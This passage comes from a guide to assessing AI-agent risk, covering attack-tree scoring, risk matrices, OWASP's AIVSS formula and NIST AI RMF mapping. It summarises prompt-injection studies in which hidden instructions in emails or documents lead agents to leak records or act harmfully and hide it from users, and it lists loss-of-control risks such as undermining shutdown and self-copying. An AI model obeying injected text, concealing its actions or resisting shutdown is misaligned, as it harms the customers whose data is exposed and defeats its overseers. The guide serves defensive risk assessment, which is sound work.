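With alternative routes, the rule instead underestimates the likelihood. If an objective has three independent routes that each work with a probability of 0.4, the probability that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the probability that at least one works is about 0.78. The rule takes the highest value, 0.4, which is about half the correct figure.

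These errors don't reliably cancel out. If an attack must achieve two objectives and has one route to each, with a 0.4 probability of success per route, its overall probability of success is 0.16. With three such routes to each objective, the overall probability is 0.61. The rule gives 0.4 in both cases, although the second attack is almost four times as likely to succeed.

Independence is also an assumption, and it probably doesn't hold for the booking agent. An agent that has accepted a customer's hidden instructions to look up records will probably also follow the instruction to send them, so the two objectives tend to succeed together and the lowest value is closer to the truth. The probability that all the objectives succeed can't exceed that of the least likely one, so the rule gives the worst possible case for objectives. Routes may also overlap, because a model that resists hidden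 text in an email may resist the same text on a web page. But the probability that at least one route works can't be lower than that of the route most likely to work, so the rule gives the most favourable case for routes. An assessor should therefore worry most about scenarios with many routes, where the rule can underestimate the likelihood.

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact. As a partial remedy, they recommend looking at the full attack surface, meaning every route that could work, as well as the easiest one. In the sandbox, for example, if the three exits were independent and each worked 0.4 of the time, closing one would lower the chance of a leak from 0.78 to 0.64. The score wouldn't change, but the developer could see the progress by counting the open routes.

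*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) helps explain what the rule measures. It shows that an analyst can calculate many different quantities from one tree, each with its own way of combining the branches. In the paper's example, a thief can get a PIN by stealing a notebook, with a probability of 0.07, or by intercepting transactions (0.95) and also breaking weak encryption (0.01). To find the most likely attack, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all succeed, then picks the route with the highest result. The encryption route has a probability of 0.0095, so the most likely attack is stealing the notebook.

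To find the least skill an attacker needs, the analyst identifies the hardest step on each route, then chooses the route where that step is easiest. This is MATRA's rule with difficulty in place of likelihood, which reverses the scale. A MATRA score is therefore easier to defend as a measure of the difficulty of the easiest attack than as a probability.

Read this way, the rule also avoids double counting. Branches often share a step, and methods that add values can count it twice. Suppose an attacker needs either step A or step B, and also either step B or step C, and the steps cost 3, 2 and 4 respectively. Step B alone is enough and costs 2, but adding the cheapest option from each pair gives 4. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the minimum-skill calculation avoids this error, because repeating a value doesn't change the highest or lowest value in a set.

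### The case against risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid that turns likelihood and impact into a score. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some AI developers include basic risk matrices in the safety frameworks for their most advanced models. The method has faced serious criticism for almost two decades.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. If frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, it can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Two people can also give opposite ratings to the same risk, because the grades require subjective judgement.

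Krisper illustrates the reversed ratings with oil leaks. A car that leaks half a litre every week gets 2 for severity and 3 for frequency, for a score of 6. A plane that leaks 100 litres every six months gets 4 for severity and 1 for frequency, for a score of 4. The plane scores lower even though it leaks more oil, 200 litres a year. Krisper puts the car's annual total at about 100 litres, but half a litre a week comes to only 26, so the example is even stronger than Krisper's figure suggests.

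MATRA's scale can produce the same result. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a statistical model for monitoring AI systems, defines risk as the expected amount of harm. Suppose Low, Moderate and High likelihood mean a 1%, 10% and 50% chance in a year, and Low, Moderate and High impact mean losses of $1,000, $10,000 and $1 million. A scenario that is Moderate on both scores 4 and has an expected loss of $1,000. One with Low likelihood and High impact scores 3, but its expected loss is $10,000. With those figures, a developer who worked down from the highest score would deal with the scenario with the smaller expected loss first.

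Another objection, which also applies to the Cloud Security Alliance's CBRA formula, is that the grades are only ranks, so multiplying them has no mathematical basis. Krisper notes that nobody would try to multiply the words "high" and "low", and that replacing them with numbers only makes the calculation look legitimate. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), which uses the same 1 to 3 scales to compare ways for agents to communicate, avoids this problem by using the product only to look up a category. MATRA's scores are safe to use in the same way, but a drop from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the risk has gone. Using the product only to look up a category still doesn't prevent reversed ratings, because the categories put the risks in order.

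Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends risk matrices as a tool for meetings. Talbot argues that they get people to discuss risks, which can be more useful than the rating itself, and help them set priorities with some consistency. Talbot agrees with most of what critics have written, but objects that they tested poorly defined matrices without the information people would put into them.

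The evidence gives this defence limited support. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities. Assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, which remained far apart even after lengthy reflection because people's values and beliefs differed. Discussion may still reveal such differences, but it doesn't guarantee agreement.

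In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested how well people read completed matrices. In two online experiments with 2,699 participants, a matrix was not always better than a short written description. People understood the matrix better when its labels reflected the real gaps between the grades, for instance 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. MATRA's labels of 1, 2 and 3 could mislead the developer into thinking its grades are evenly spaced.

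### Why MATRA keeps three grades

Van hamme and colleagues had no data from which to calculate the chance that a particular email would fool a particular agent, so they relied on expert judgement. They chose coarse, three-grade scales because these limit how much false precision an expert can add and are easy for decision-makers to understand. They also rated each route separately, so another person can check and dispute each rating. In future they would like to use results from attack tests and operating logs, and they say an assessor can replace the grades with full numerical estimates without changing the rest of the method.

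The argument for recording separate ratings is stronger than the argument for using only three grades. A coarse scale avoids false precision, but it also hides uncertainty. An expert who thinks a leak has a 2% chance and one who thinks the chance is anywhere from 1% to 30% might both write "Low". Small disagreements also matter more near the boundary between two grades, because moving from Low to Moderate doubles the score.

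Krisper recommends replacing the grades with ranges and probabilities. The assessor estimates a plausible range for each factor, has a computer draw thousands of random combinations, and plots how likely the losses are to exceed each amount. This needs judgement too, but it shows how uncertain the result is. For example, the developer might put the chance of a leak next year at 1% to 10% and the cost at $50,000 to $500,000, which gives an expected loss of $500 to $50,000. A restriction on outgoing email that cost $200 a year and removed most of the risk would be worth buying even if the expected loss were only $500.

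For the booking business, the three grades are enough to show that the default settings are unsafe and which exits need closing. If the developer has to choose between two expensive controls that both lead to a score of 3, they should estimate ranges, because the grades are too coarse to separate the two.

Whatever the scale, the assessor has to specify the event and the period. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the probability of harm can be low for a single interaction with an AI system and high for a year of interactions with many people. If one support email in 10,000 led to a leak, most people would call the likelihood low, but a business that received 5,000 emails a year would have a 39% chance of at least one leak that year. Cox similarly recommended using risk matrices only with caution and with careful explanations of the judgements behind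 them.

### Harm to people outside the business

MATRA measures impact by how badly the business would suffer. Customers feature mostly as a source of legal penalties, or as targets whom an attacker could trick through the agent. But the harm to customers can be much greater than the harm to the business. If the agent sends a customer's address to a violent former partner, the developer may have to apologise and report the mistake, but the customer could be in danger.

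Some of these people have no dealings with the developer. The booking platform sells its service to other businesses, so the people who lose their appointments when the agent cancels the wrong bookings may never have heard of the company that runs it. Nobody would ask them to grade the impact, because the assessor asks only the people responsible for the system.

An asset-based analysis also tends to miss harm that occurs while every asset is intact. The agent might keep a customer's remark about an illness for years, or give worse answers to people who write in poor English. In both cases the database is confidential, correct and available. Van hamme and colleagues state that they did no privacy-specific threat modelling and that systems handling personal data need it. The effect shows in their grades, where they mark the confidentiality of the agent's memory and messaging accounts as not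 applicable to this deployment, although both are likely to contain what customers have written to the agent.

An impact assessment for people starts with everyone the system could affect, including non-users. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation describes what it does with the data, judges whether this is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to the people concerned and lists the measures that will reduce them. MATRA has no equivalent step for judging necessity. Considering necessity could lead the developer to ask whether the agent needs long-term memory of customers, and removing that memory would protect them better than securing it.

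The EU AI Act requires certain organisations, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use most kinds of high-risk AI system. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how those affected can complain. An ordinary booking assistant would probably fall outside this duty, but its developer could still use the same questions.

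The simplest way to bring the answers into the risk map is to add a second impact grade, based on what would happen to the worst-affected person. The grades below are examples for the booking business and don't come from MATRA.

| Event | Impact on the business | Impact on other people |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends one person's address to a stranger | Low: an apology and perhaps a report to the regulator | High if the stranger is dangerous to that person |
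| The agent cancels paid bookings | Moderate to High: refunds and days of repairs | Moderate: missed appointments, or worse if they were medical |
| The agent stores remarks about customers' health | Low unless somebody finds out | Moderate: loss of privacy, even without a leak |
| The agent gives some groups of customers worse answers | Low: a few lost sales | Moderate: unequal access to a service |

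The developer should keep the two grades separate, because averaging them would hide the danger to the person in the first row. If either grade is High, the event needs the attention normally given to a High impact.

Grading impact by the harm to the worst-affected person can still understate small harms that affect many people. If an agent mistreats one in 50 of a company's million customers, it harms 20,000 people, though each may lose only a few minutes. The assessor should therefore record how many people an event could affect as well as how badly.

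*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a method for assessing harm to society as a whole. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power and aerospace. The traditional version assumes that experts can identify most failures in advance, which is difficult with AI. In the adapted version, assessors look for hazards in a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the actions it can take and the areas of life it could affect. They trace how each hazard could harm society, assign it to a broad risk band, and write down their assumptions and uncertainty. A company that supplies agents to millions of people has good reason to do this work, but the booking developer can learn most of what matters by asking a few customers which of the agent's mistakes would hurt them.

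## Scoring weaknesses and testing the estimates

An assessor who wants a finer or better-supported estimate than MATRA's three grades can score each weakness with a published formula, or attack the agent and count how often the attacks succeed. The best-known formula for agents is OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), but it mainly measures severity, so the assessor still needs tests to estimate likelihood.

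### The base score

AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to grade flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. The assessor answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw. Some cover whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, what access the attacker needs beforehand and whether a user has to do something. Others cover the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the system with the flaw and in other systems it can affect. Flaws in agents often score as more severe on this second group because agents' tools connect them to many other systems.

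A CVSS 4.0 score is based on expert opinion. OWASP explains that the system sorts the possible sets of answers into groups of similar severity, and that experts gave each group a score. A calculator looks up the group's score and lowers it if the flaw is milder than the worst case in the group.

CVSS alone can underrate flaws in agents. *SkillVetBench* (2026), which examines add-on skills for agents, reports CVSS scores of 1.84 for data exposure and 2.30 for supply chain problems. Both count as low, but the evaluation still marked these skills as suspicious, because their instructions could lead an agent to send data out or load harmful code while running.

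### The ten factors and the formula

AIVSS therefore adds ten features of the agent, each scored 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present. The table shows the scores for the booking agent and for one of OWASP's examples, which the calculation below uses. The booking agent's scores come from applying the rubric to that deployment and don't appear in OWASP's document.

| Factor | What earns a 1 | OWASP's example | Booking agent |
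|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without a person's approval | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools | 0 | 1 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly drives its actions | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Wide range of signals shapes its decisions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies a lot, with weak safeguards | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Memory lasts across sessions | 1 | 1 |
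| Identity | Can take on different roles while running | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or write and run code | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6.5** | **7** |

The formula is:

Uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift fills part of the gap between the base score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown a working attack and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial controls and 0.67 for strong, validated controls. The assessor uses a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1.00 by default, unless there is reason to choose other values.

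In the example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant through conversation, until it gives inaccurate answers without alerting anyone. The base score is only 2.1, because the attack takes skill and does little direct damage. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The gap above the base score is 10 − 2.1 = 7.9.
2. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98.
3. The base score and uplift add up to 7.08.
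4. With no effective controls, the mitigation factor is 1.00 and the final score is 7.1.

AIVSS uses the CVSS severity bands, in which Medium starts at 4.0, High at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0. The agent's features have raised this flaw's rating from Low to High. When the uplift is much larger than the base score, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by shortening its memory or requiring more approvals, because fixing the original flaw would change little.

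### What version 0.8 changed

This formula belongs to version 0.8, which was released on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). An earlier version averaged the base score and the factor total before applying the threat multiplier, so an agent's features could lower the score. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, a base score of 9.4 and a factor total of 8.5 gave a final score of 8.7. Version 0.8 gives the same scenario 9.9. It also replaces one of the ten factors, goal-driven planning, with reliance on ordinary language.

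Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, and the old formula is still in use. *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), an analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, used version 0.5. It assigns an AIVSS score of 6.3 to one threat with a base score of 8.9, which implies a factor total of 4. With that total, the new formula would give 9.3, moving the threat from Medium to Critical.

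### What the score adds to judgement

In OWASP's ten worked examples, the uplift barely changes the order of findings, although OWASP says it can reshuffle them significantly. It only breaks a tie at the top and moves cascading failures just ahead of identity impersonation. Those two findings are both in the Critical band, where OWASP advises against ranking by decimals. The final scores are also bunched together, running from 7.1 to 10.0 with seven Critical and three High, whereas the base scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands.

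This bunching is worse within a single deployment. If the booking agent's factor total stayed at 7, every uncontrolled flaw would score at least 6.8, and any flaw with a base score of 6.8 or more would be Critical. The flaws would rank in the same order as under CVSS. OWASP asks assessors to score the factors separately for each flaw, which can change the order, but features such as long-term memory belong to the agent, so they will often score the same across flaws.

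The mitigation factor affects the score much more. Strong controls cap the score at 6.7, so no flaw can reach High, and partial controls cap it at 8.3, so none can reach Critical. An assessor who overrates one filter could lower a flaw from Critical to Medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor for strong controls a provisional value that its designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their controls work.

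The other weights don't come from incident data either. The ten factors count equally, although reliance on ordinary language probably doesn't add exactly as much risk as access to powerful tools. When OWASP surveyed its contributors in December 2025, they ranked access control violations as the most severe of its ten risk categories, with goal manipulation close behind. Yet the worked example for goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten. That example is a mild case, so its low score doesn't prove the formula wrong, but the ten scores can't be read as a ranking of the categories.

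AIVSS also works poorly for accidents. Several CVSS questions only make sense if there is an attacker, and the booking agent can issue a faulty database command without one. An assessor could make up answers to those questions, but the resulting score would mean little.

Like MATRA's separate ratings for each route, the system lets two assessors trace a disagreement to a particular answer. That is a good reason for a company with a long list of findings from several teams to use it. The booking developer could get most of the benefit by answering the ten questions without calculating anything.

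OWASP is also working on a decision tree that would lead to an action instead of a number. *AIVSS* is an unfinished draft from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws. It lists four outcomes: defer the fix, schedule it, make it ahead of schedule or make it immediately. A decision tree would avoid the false precision of decimal scores, but the draft doesn't yet contain the questions that lead to each outcome.

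### Testing a research assistant

Tests can provide evidence missing from the formula. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) tested a research assistant made by NVIDIA. When a user asks for a report, the assistant searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes the final version.

The researchers wrote 22 threat scenarios, each with an entry point, a goal for the attacker and a measure of success. In eight scenarios the user made a harmful request, and in the other 14 the assistant retrieved material containing hidden instructions. They ran 21 attacks per scenario, five times each because the model's behaviour varies, for a total of 2,310 runs. They checked every run at three stages to see whether the attack grew stronger or weaker on its way to the final report.

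To test the hidden instructions, Ghosh and colleagues inserted the hostile text directly into the search results. If they had planted a document for the assistant to find, the outcome would have depended on both whether the search found it and whether the model obeyed it. The results therefore estimate how likely hostile text is to do harm once it reaches the assistant, but not how often it would get there.

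Most results are average risk scores, where each attack scores 0 if it failed, 0.5 if it partly succeeded and 1 if it fully succeeded. An average of 0.4 could mean that 40% of attacks fully succeeded or that 80% partly did.

| Risk category or source | Result without added defences |
|---|---|
| All harmful requests by the user | 0.42 at the first stage, 0.44 in the final report |
| All hidden instructions in retrieved material | 0.38 at the first stage, 0.17 in the final report |
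| Unsafe content | About 0.6 at every stage |
| Exposure of data | Among the highest scores throughout |
| Malicious links and code | High at first, much lower in the final report |
| False information, incomplete tasks | Comparatively low |

Rewriting the report several times filtered out many hidden instructions but did not protect against a user who wanted something harmful. Low average attack success rates did not guarantee safety, because at least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios, and one success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

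Ghosh and colleagues then tested two defences. They first told the model that writes the final report not to include links or text unrelated to the topic. On the scenarios this rule was meant to stop, the risk score fell by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded in each. In a separate test of 2,200 requests for unsafe content, they combined rules in the prompts with a guard model, a small model that screens text. The share of successful attacks fell from 24.0% to 3.7%. Those that still succeeded included requests for personal information and unauthorised advice.

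The booking developer shouldn't expect the same improvement from a guard model. The larger drop came from blocking users' own harmful requests, while the main threat to the booking business is hidden text in an email. The tests also didn't cover misuse of powerful tools or accidental damage, because the research assistant's tools could only search and read.

The measurements contain errors. A language model judged most of the attacks in the first test, and its scores exactly matched those given by people on 76.8% of 99 reports. In the second test, using a different judge lowered the success rate without defences from 24% to 21%.

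### Success rates from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with cash prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models through text such as emails, web pages and code. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from its user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

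Claude Opus 4.5's results show how much a rate depends on what the researchers count:

- 0.5% of all attempts succeeded, including early and clumsy ones;
- 2.5% succeeded when the researchers replayed 2,679 attacks that had already beaten at least one model;
- 35% of the scenarios, 13 out of 37, had at least one successful attack.

All three figures are correct. The first describes an average attempt by a motivated participant, and the second describes an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks. The third is closest to what a determined group could eventually achieve. An assessor who wrote only "0.5%" in the risk map would probably understate the danger from such a group.

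Tests of newer models show equally wide variation. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on average 37.0% of the time in email, 7.4% on the software platform GitHub and 0% in the workplace chat program Slack. These percentages are consistent with about 27 test cases per setting. With so few cases, a true rate of up to about 10% could easily produce no successes in Slack. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested models that process documents, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time on average. Four kinds of attack succeeded in 5% of cases or fewer, so others must have succeeded much more often.

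### Why the rates do not transfer

Two of these studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. In the competition, 1.3% of attacks on it succeeded. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, 8.4% succeeded, more than six times the rate in the competition. The two studies used different attacks, tasks and tests of success.

The way success is measured can noticeably change the reported rate. Across all models, *INFUSE* reports a success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the attacks and 15.4% when a fixed rule did. A model with a low attack success rate may also complete fewer of its own tasks under attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 75.0% of its tasks normally but only 52.6% under attack. If the booking agent stopped working whenever it saw a suspicious email, it could avoid some attacks but would leave customers without an answer.

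Participants in the competition also knew more than most real attackers, because they could see the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and caution against treating them as measures of security in real deployments. A customer of the booking business would know less but, unlike the participants, could write again after seeing the agent's reply.

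The software around the model also matters, as AgentCanary showed by comparing OpenClaw with a rival. A rate for the model alone leaves out the agent's tools, permissions and approval steps. A benchmark also doesn't measure how many attacks a particular business will receive. Every attempt in a competition is hostile, but most of the booking agent's emails are ordinary questions.

Published rates are still useful for choosing between models and for challenging unrealistic estimates. If people broke every model in a large competition, an assessor can't justify a likelihood of zero. The models' ranking may carry over better than the rates, since Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant both in the competition and when the researchers replayed the attacks. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came last in the competition, did better than two other models in the replay.

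### Measuring the agent itself

Testing the actual deployment gives better evidence for a risk map. The booking developer could make a copy of the system with invented customers, send all outgoing messages to a test inbox and email the agent a varied set of attacks. If three of 200 attack emails cause leaks, the success rate is 1.5%, but with so few leaks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%.

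To turn this into a likelihood for the year, the developer also has to estimate how many such emails will arrive. If p is the success rate and n the number of attempts, and the attempts are independent, then

Likelihood of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 hostile emails a year, the likelihood is 26%, with a confidence interval of 6% to 59%. The test has replaced one of the two guesses, but the developer still needs support logs or reports from similar businesses to estimate the other, the number of hostile emails. The real uncertainty is wider than the interval, because attackers may use methods the developer didn't try, and their attempts aren't independent if they learn from each failure.

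Even if 200 attacks cause no leaks, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, so the developer should write "no leaks in 200 attempts" on the risk map rather than "secure against injection".

The same approach works for accidents, and may be even more useful there because the developer knows what routine requests look like. The developer could ask the agent 200 times, in different words, to cancel old unpaid bookings in a copy of the database, and count how often it cancels paid ones. This count would be a much better basis for a likelihood estimate than MATRA's Moderate grade. Repeating both tests with a control switched on would show how much the control helps and provide the validation that AIVSS requires for its strongest mitigation factor.

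### What to record beside each score

A score is hard to use later if nobody knows where it came from. The table shows a record for the risk that a customer's email makes the booking agent leak other people's details, based on the invented test results above.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score and method | The result, the version of the scoring system and every input | High likelihood and High impact on MATRA's scales |
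| Evidence | Test results, incidents or judgement, with the number of attempts | Three leaks in 200 attack emails; the number of hostile emails a year is a guess |
| Date | When the test took place, as well as when someone assigned the score | The day of the test |
| Versions | The exact model, agent software, plugins and settings | Full version names for Claude, OpenClaw and the email plugin; sandbox off |
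| Test conditions | What the attacker knew, which controls were on and what counted as success | Attacker knew the agent's purpose but not its tools; any invented customer's details in an outgoing message counted |
| Confidence | A range or a grade, with the main reason for doubt | Low: 6% to 59% a year, and no attacker adapted to the replies |

OWASP publishes a template for AIVSS reports that covers part of this. It requires the system's name, the date, the assessor, the CVSS answers, the ten factor scores and the multipliers. The system's version is optional, and the template has no separate fields for the AIVSS version, the evidence or the assessor's confidence. An organisation that uses the template should add all three. Without the AIVSS version, a reader can't tell whether a score rose because the agent became more dangerous or because the formula changed.

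Confidence should have its own field because it doesn't depend on how high the risk is. The developer might be sure that a harmful plugin could steal every password on the workstation, yet have almost no idea how likely such a plugin is. A small test that reduces this doubt can be more useful than adding another control for a risk the developer already understands.

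## Fitting the assessment into NIST's Map function and other frameworks

An organisation that has to explain its assessment to a customer, an auditor or a regulator will often need to do so in the terms of a published framework. The best known in the United States is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which is voluntary and covers AI systems of every kind. Its central chapter, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work into four functions:

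- Govern sets the policies, responsibilities and tolerance for risk that apply across the organisation.
- Map establishes the context of a system and identifies its risks.
- Measure tests those risks and tracks them over time.
- Manage decides how to respond to them and provides the money and staff.

Govern applies across the other three functions. Once it is in place, most organisations start with Map, although NIST allows any order and says the actions are not a checklist. Each function has numbered categories and subcategories, and Map has five categories and 18 subcategories.

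### The five Map categories

Map 1 covers context. The organisation writes down what the system is for, who will use it, where it will run, which laws and norms apply, and what good or harm it could do. It also records its assumptions, its business reasons and the system's requirements. The booking developer's inventory record already contains much of this, but not its risk tolerance (Map 1.5). The developer should set this tolerance before seeing any scores, because afterwards it is tempting to tolerate whatever the scores are. A usable tolerance would be "less than a 5% chance a year that one customer's details reach another".

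In Map 2, which NIST calls "categorization", the organisation describes the system's tasks and methods, the limits of its knowledge, how people will use and oversee its output, and how to test it properly. None of this requires assigning a tier. Tiering fits better under Govern 1.3, where the organisation decides how much risk management a system needs. NIST supplies no tiers for this, but the OCC includes illustrative ones in its framework for bank examiners.

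Under Map 3, the organisation compares the system's expected benefits with its costs, including the non-monetary costs of errors. It also defines the system's scope, the skills its operators need and the arrangements for human oversight. The six steps of the assessment cover only what could go wrong, so the organisation has to add the benefits here. A moderate risk may be worth taking if the agent saves the developer ten hours of email a week, but probably isn't if it saves 20 minutes.

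Map 4 covers the risks and benefits of every component, including third-party software and data. In the booking business, Claude, OpenClaw, the email plugin and Telegram would each need an entry. One of Map 4's two subcategories covers technological and legal risks, such as infringing intellectual property, and the other covers the controls on each component.

Most of the risk map belongs under Map 4, but the fit is loose. None of Map's 18 subcategories mentions security or attackers by name, yet under Measure 2.7 the organisation evaluates security "as identified in the map function". A careful team could complete all of Map without identifying any attacks to test, so the team needs a threat modelling method from elsewhere, such as STRIDE or MAESTRO.

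Map 5 covers impacts on individuals, groups, communities, organisations and society. The organisation estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, good or bad, from the system's expected use, experience with similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. It also assigns someone to stay in touch with the people affected. MATRA's impact grades measure harm to the business, so they would cover only part of this. The second grade, for the worst-affected person, covers much of the rest.

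The table matches the six steps of the assessment to the framework.

| Step | Where it belongs | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and description | Govern 1.6 for the list of systems; Map 1 and Map 2 for the description of each | Map starts from a known system, so it won't find an unlisted agent |
| Tiering | Govern 1.3, using the tolerance from Map 1.5 | Map 2 doesn't produce a tier |
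| Threat mapping | Map 4 | The assessor has to bring a threat catalogue |
| Impact analysis | Map 5, with the costs from Map 3.2 | People outside the business count too |
| Scoring and testing | Map 5.1 for the first estimate of likelihood; Measure for the tests | Test results should replace the first estimate |
| Decision | The end of Map, then Manage 1 | There are two decisions |

### From the map to a decision

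By the end of Map, NIST expects an organisation to know enough for an "initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. The booking developer could already decide against the default settings at this point, without running any tests. The risk map shows that a customer's email can lead the agent to other people's records and that the only safeguard is Claude's own resistance, which is not enough.

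If the organisation goes ahead, it moves on to the Measure function. There it chooses tests for the mapped risks, starting with the most significant, and documents any risk that it will not or cannot measure. For example, the developer can send attack emails to a copy of the system but can't measure how likely a plugin's supplier is to suffer a break-in, and should document that. NIST also wants the regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers, so a solo developer would have to find an outsider.

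Measure 2.6 requires a system's remaining safety risk to stay within the tolerance from Map 1.5. A developer can make the same comparison for a data leak. In the invented test from the previous section, the estimated chance of a leak ran from 6% to 59% a year. If the tolerance is 5%, the whole range is too high and the agent isn't ready. A tolerance of 10% falls inside the range, so the developer would need more tests or another control before deciding.

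The second decision comes under Manage 1.1, where the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to proceed. It then ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. It can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each risk. The developer might mitigate the risk of a leak by restricting outgoing email, transfer part of the cost to an insurer, avoid poisoned memory by switching long-term memory off, and accept an occasional wrong date.

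Under Manage 2.1, the organisation also considers alternatives that don't use AI. A web page where customers change their own bookings would handle the most common request and wouldn't be vulnerable to prompt injection. An assessor who thinks only about how to secure the agent may overlook this option.

NIST's Manage 1.4 defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which is hard to apply because scores like MATRA's are only ranks and can't be added. A list of the remaining risks, with the evidence for each, is more useful than a total to the customers and buyers that the subcategory is meant to inform.

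Some findings belong in Govern instead. If the risk map shows that an outage at Anthropic would leave customers without replies, the organisation needs a contingency plan (Govern 6.2). It also needs a safe way to retire any agent that the map shows is unused (Govern 1.7).

### What the framework leaves open for agents

*Mind The Gap* (2026), a comparison of legal frameworks, notes that the AI RMF does not define agentic AI separately. Agents fall under its general definition of an AI system, which covers machines that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions at any level from full human control to full autonomy. The framework therefore applies to the booking agent, but it lacks detail about systems that act.

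Map 2.2 calls for documentation that should help people "when making decisions and taking subsequent actions". That wording suits a model that advises a loan officer. The booking agent takes the subsequent action itself, so a note about the limits of its knowledge does little good unless somebody turns it into a permission limit or an approval step.

NIST's profile for generative AI, which adapts the framework to models that produce text and images, doesn't fill this gap. According to *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026), organisations that follow it still have to design their own ways to register agents, enforce policies, limit running agents and remove access when an agent is retired. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) goes too far in saying that the profile "mandates" continuous discovery of assets and tracking of tool permissions. The profile is voluntary,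 and Galdon Clavell and colleagues found nothing in it that matched their category for agentic AI.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that a version of the framework for agents would need enforceable limits on an agent's autonomy and authority. It would also need to assess the agent's whole course of action, including how it revises its plans, chooses tools and changes its surroundings over many steps. An assessor who filled in Map 4 one component at a time could miss the chains of threats that MAESTRO is meant to identify.

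### What the Berkeley profile adds under Map

In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and colleagues. It keeps NIST's four functions and adds guidance for agents. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the part on Map sorts agents' risks into seven groups, which include:

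- discrimination and toxic content, which feedback loops can amplify;
- loss of privacy and security, for instance through an agent's memory;
- misinformation, when one agent's error becomes another agent's input;
- misuse, such as automated fraud or help with several stages of a cyberattack;
- problems between people and agents, such as excessive trust and weaker oversight;
- loss of control, when an agent acts faster than its monitors can respond, undermines a shutdown or makes copies of itself.

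The profile also warns that an agent's capabilities can combine to create threats that none of them poses alone. For example, the booking agent can leak records only if it has both access to them and a way to send them out. An assessor can look for such threats by asking what the agent could do with each pair of tools in the inventory.

The profile also warns that thorough logging, a control this assessment has relied on, can amount to continuous surveillance even though it helps investigators. A full log of the booking agent would hold a second copy of what customers wrote, including their private details. The profile recommends logging only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypting the logs, and deleting them after a set period.

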